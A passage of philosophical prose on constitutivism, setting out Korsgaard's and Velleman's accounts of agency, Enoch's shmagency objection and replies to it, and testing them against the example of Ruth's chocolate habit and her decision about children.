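Ruth can decide not to care about being a typical human being, but she can less easily decide not to act at all, since deciding is already a step toward acting. Several philosophers have therefore looked for standards in agency itself. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, calls these views constitutivism and names Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman as their most influential recent defenders.

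Someone who moves chess pieces around a board with no interest in checkmate isn't playing chess, even badly. If acting had a built-in aim in the same way, everyone who acts would be subject to that aim, whatever else she wanted. Velleman thinks the aim is to make sense to oneself, so we tend to do what we can understand ourselves as doing. Korsgaard thinks it is to make oneself into a single agent, whose actions come from her as a whole and not from whichever impulse is strongest.

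Fyfe (2023), in *Constructing Our Moral World*, sets out how Korsgaard gets from agency to morality.

1. When people act for an end they have freely chosen, they must regard it as worth choosing.
2. They can't regard it this way because the end was already good in itself, so they must take their own choice to make it worth choosing.
3. So anyone who acts is committed to treating her own choices as a source of value.
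4. If she treats her own choices this way, she must treat other people's choices the same way.
5. So anyone who acts is committed to treating everyone's choices as a source of value.

In Fyfe's example, an IT worker gets a free haircut by pretending to be a firefighter. The barber is close to bankruptcy, and the lie bypasses his choice about who gets a free haircut, as if only the customer's ends counted. Fyfe thinks the fourth step is the hardest to defend. Someone who stopped at the third would hold something like Jean-Paul Sartre's existentialism, valuing her own free choices with no commitment to anyone else's.

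The argument's first step already raises a problem for us, because it depends on what is "freely chosen". To apply it to Ruth, we need to know whether she freely chooses the chocolate at nine o'clock, and that takes us back to Frankfurt and Watson. Korsgaard's idea of a unified agent may do better here. Ruth's decision about children fits with her work, her solitude and the way she plans her years, while the chocolate breaks a rule she made that morning. But she would be just as unified if she dropped the rule and enjoyed her chocolate in peace, so Korsgaard's standard gives her a reason to settle the conflict but doesn't determine which way.

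Constitutivism is in effect a functional account in which the relevant kind is "agent" instead of "oak" or "human being". Fyfe, for instance, uses the philosophy of biology to defend the theory of agency that he thinks Korsgaard needs. He argues that every living organism acts, because its organization works on itself in a special way, and then turns to what is different about people. Being an agent is harder to disown than being a member of those other kinds, but it also sets a less specific standard, since Ruth and a sister who wanted four children are agents in exactly the same sense.

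### Agents and shmagents

Enoch doubts that we gain anything by moving from biology to agency. His objection, first published in 2006, imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim supposedly built into agency. If we tell the shmagent that its movements don't count as actions, it will reply that it is happy with shmactions. Likewise, if someone enjoys "shmess", a game similar to chess, proving to her that she isn't playing chess doesn't give her a reason to switch. Even if agency has a built-in standard, then, that standard alone doesn't give anyone a reason to be an agent.

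The usual answer is that only an agent can ask this question, because asking for a reason, weighing it and acting on it is already being an agent. By contrast, a person can discuss whether to play chess without making a move. Watson had made a similar point about values. Ruth can reject any of her principles, but only from the standpoint of others she still holds. If she tried to reject all of them at once, she would have no standpoint left from which to do so.

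The answer does show something odd about the shmagent's question, but it's less clear that it answers the question, because you can be unable to avoid an activity without having a reason to do it well. If a guard forced you to play chess every day for the rest of your life, you couldn't escape the game, but you might have no reason to try to win. Ruth can't escape her appetite either, and we didn't take that to show that she values whatever she craves.

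Other defenders of constitutivism think they can defend it without appealing to inescapability. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, Ruth has reasons to help her sister because they are sisters, though she never had a reason to become a sister. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Silverstein argues that both sides are wrong about where the authority of agency's standard comes from. He adds that this authority doesn't depend on agency validating itself, so worries about circularity are misplaced.

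These replies weaken Enoch's objection considerably. If a standard had authority only when we had a further reason to accept it, no standard could have authority, including the one Enoch would use to judge that further reason. But the replies also help less ambitious theories. If agency can give Ruth reasons even if no one has first proved that she should be an agent, a defender of Foot can say the same about being human, and a defender of Watson can say it about Ruth's considered judgments. We would then need another way to compare the standards.

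### Where each account has to stop

If a purposeless process such as natural selection can produce original purposes, functional accounts can end one regress that troubles preference accounts. This would explain where a standard came from, but not why Ruth should accept it. On that question, functional accounts face the same difficulty as preference accounts, but at a later stage, because a biologist can finish her work on the sweet tooth before Ruth asks why its function matters, whereas Yudkowsky has to defend his idealizing conditions before he can say what anyone values.

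When the question does arise, the biologist has a harder time answering it. Someone who starts from Ruth's preferences can remind her that she wants to see her sister's children grow up and that diabetes might prevent it. If she replies that she doesn't care about that either, he has misjudged her and can revise his account. The biologist can't respond this way when Ruth says she doesn't care what her taste evolved to do, because the biologist's account was never a description of what Ruth cares about. The accounts based on agency fall between these two. They appeal to something Ruth can't easily disown, but very little about chocolate or children follows from it.

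We can fairly ask that a standard connect with something in Ruth as she is now, but not that it move her even if she cared about nothing, since no account could supply an argument that would. Facts about function sometimes make this connection. Suppose Ruth learns that her chocolate habit lasted because it relieves the tension of the working day. She may recognize this at once and realize that what she wants at nine o'clock is rest. If she doesn't, the explanation may be false, it may be true but have little to do with her values, or she may be deceiving herself. Under Frankfurt's test, we would take her word for it. Watson's definition makes an exception for self-deception but doesn't say how to detect it. To detect it, someone would have to look at how the habit started and what keeps it going.
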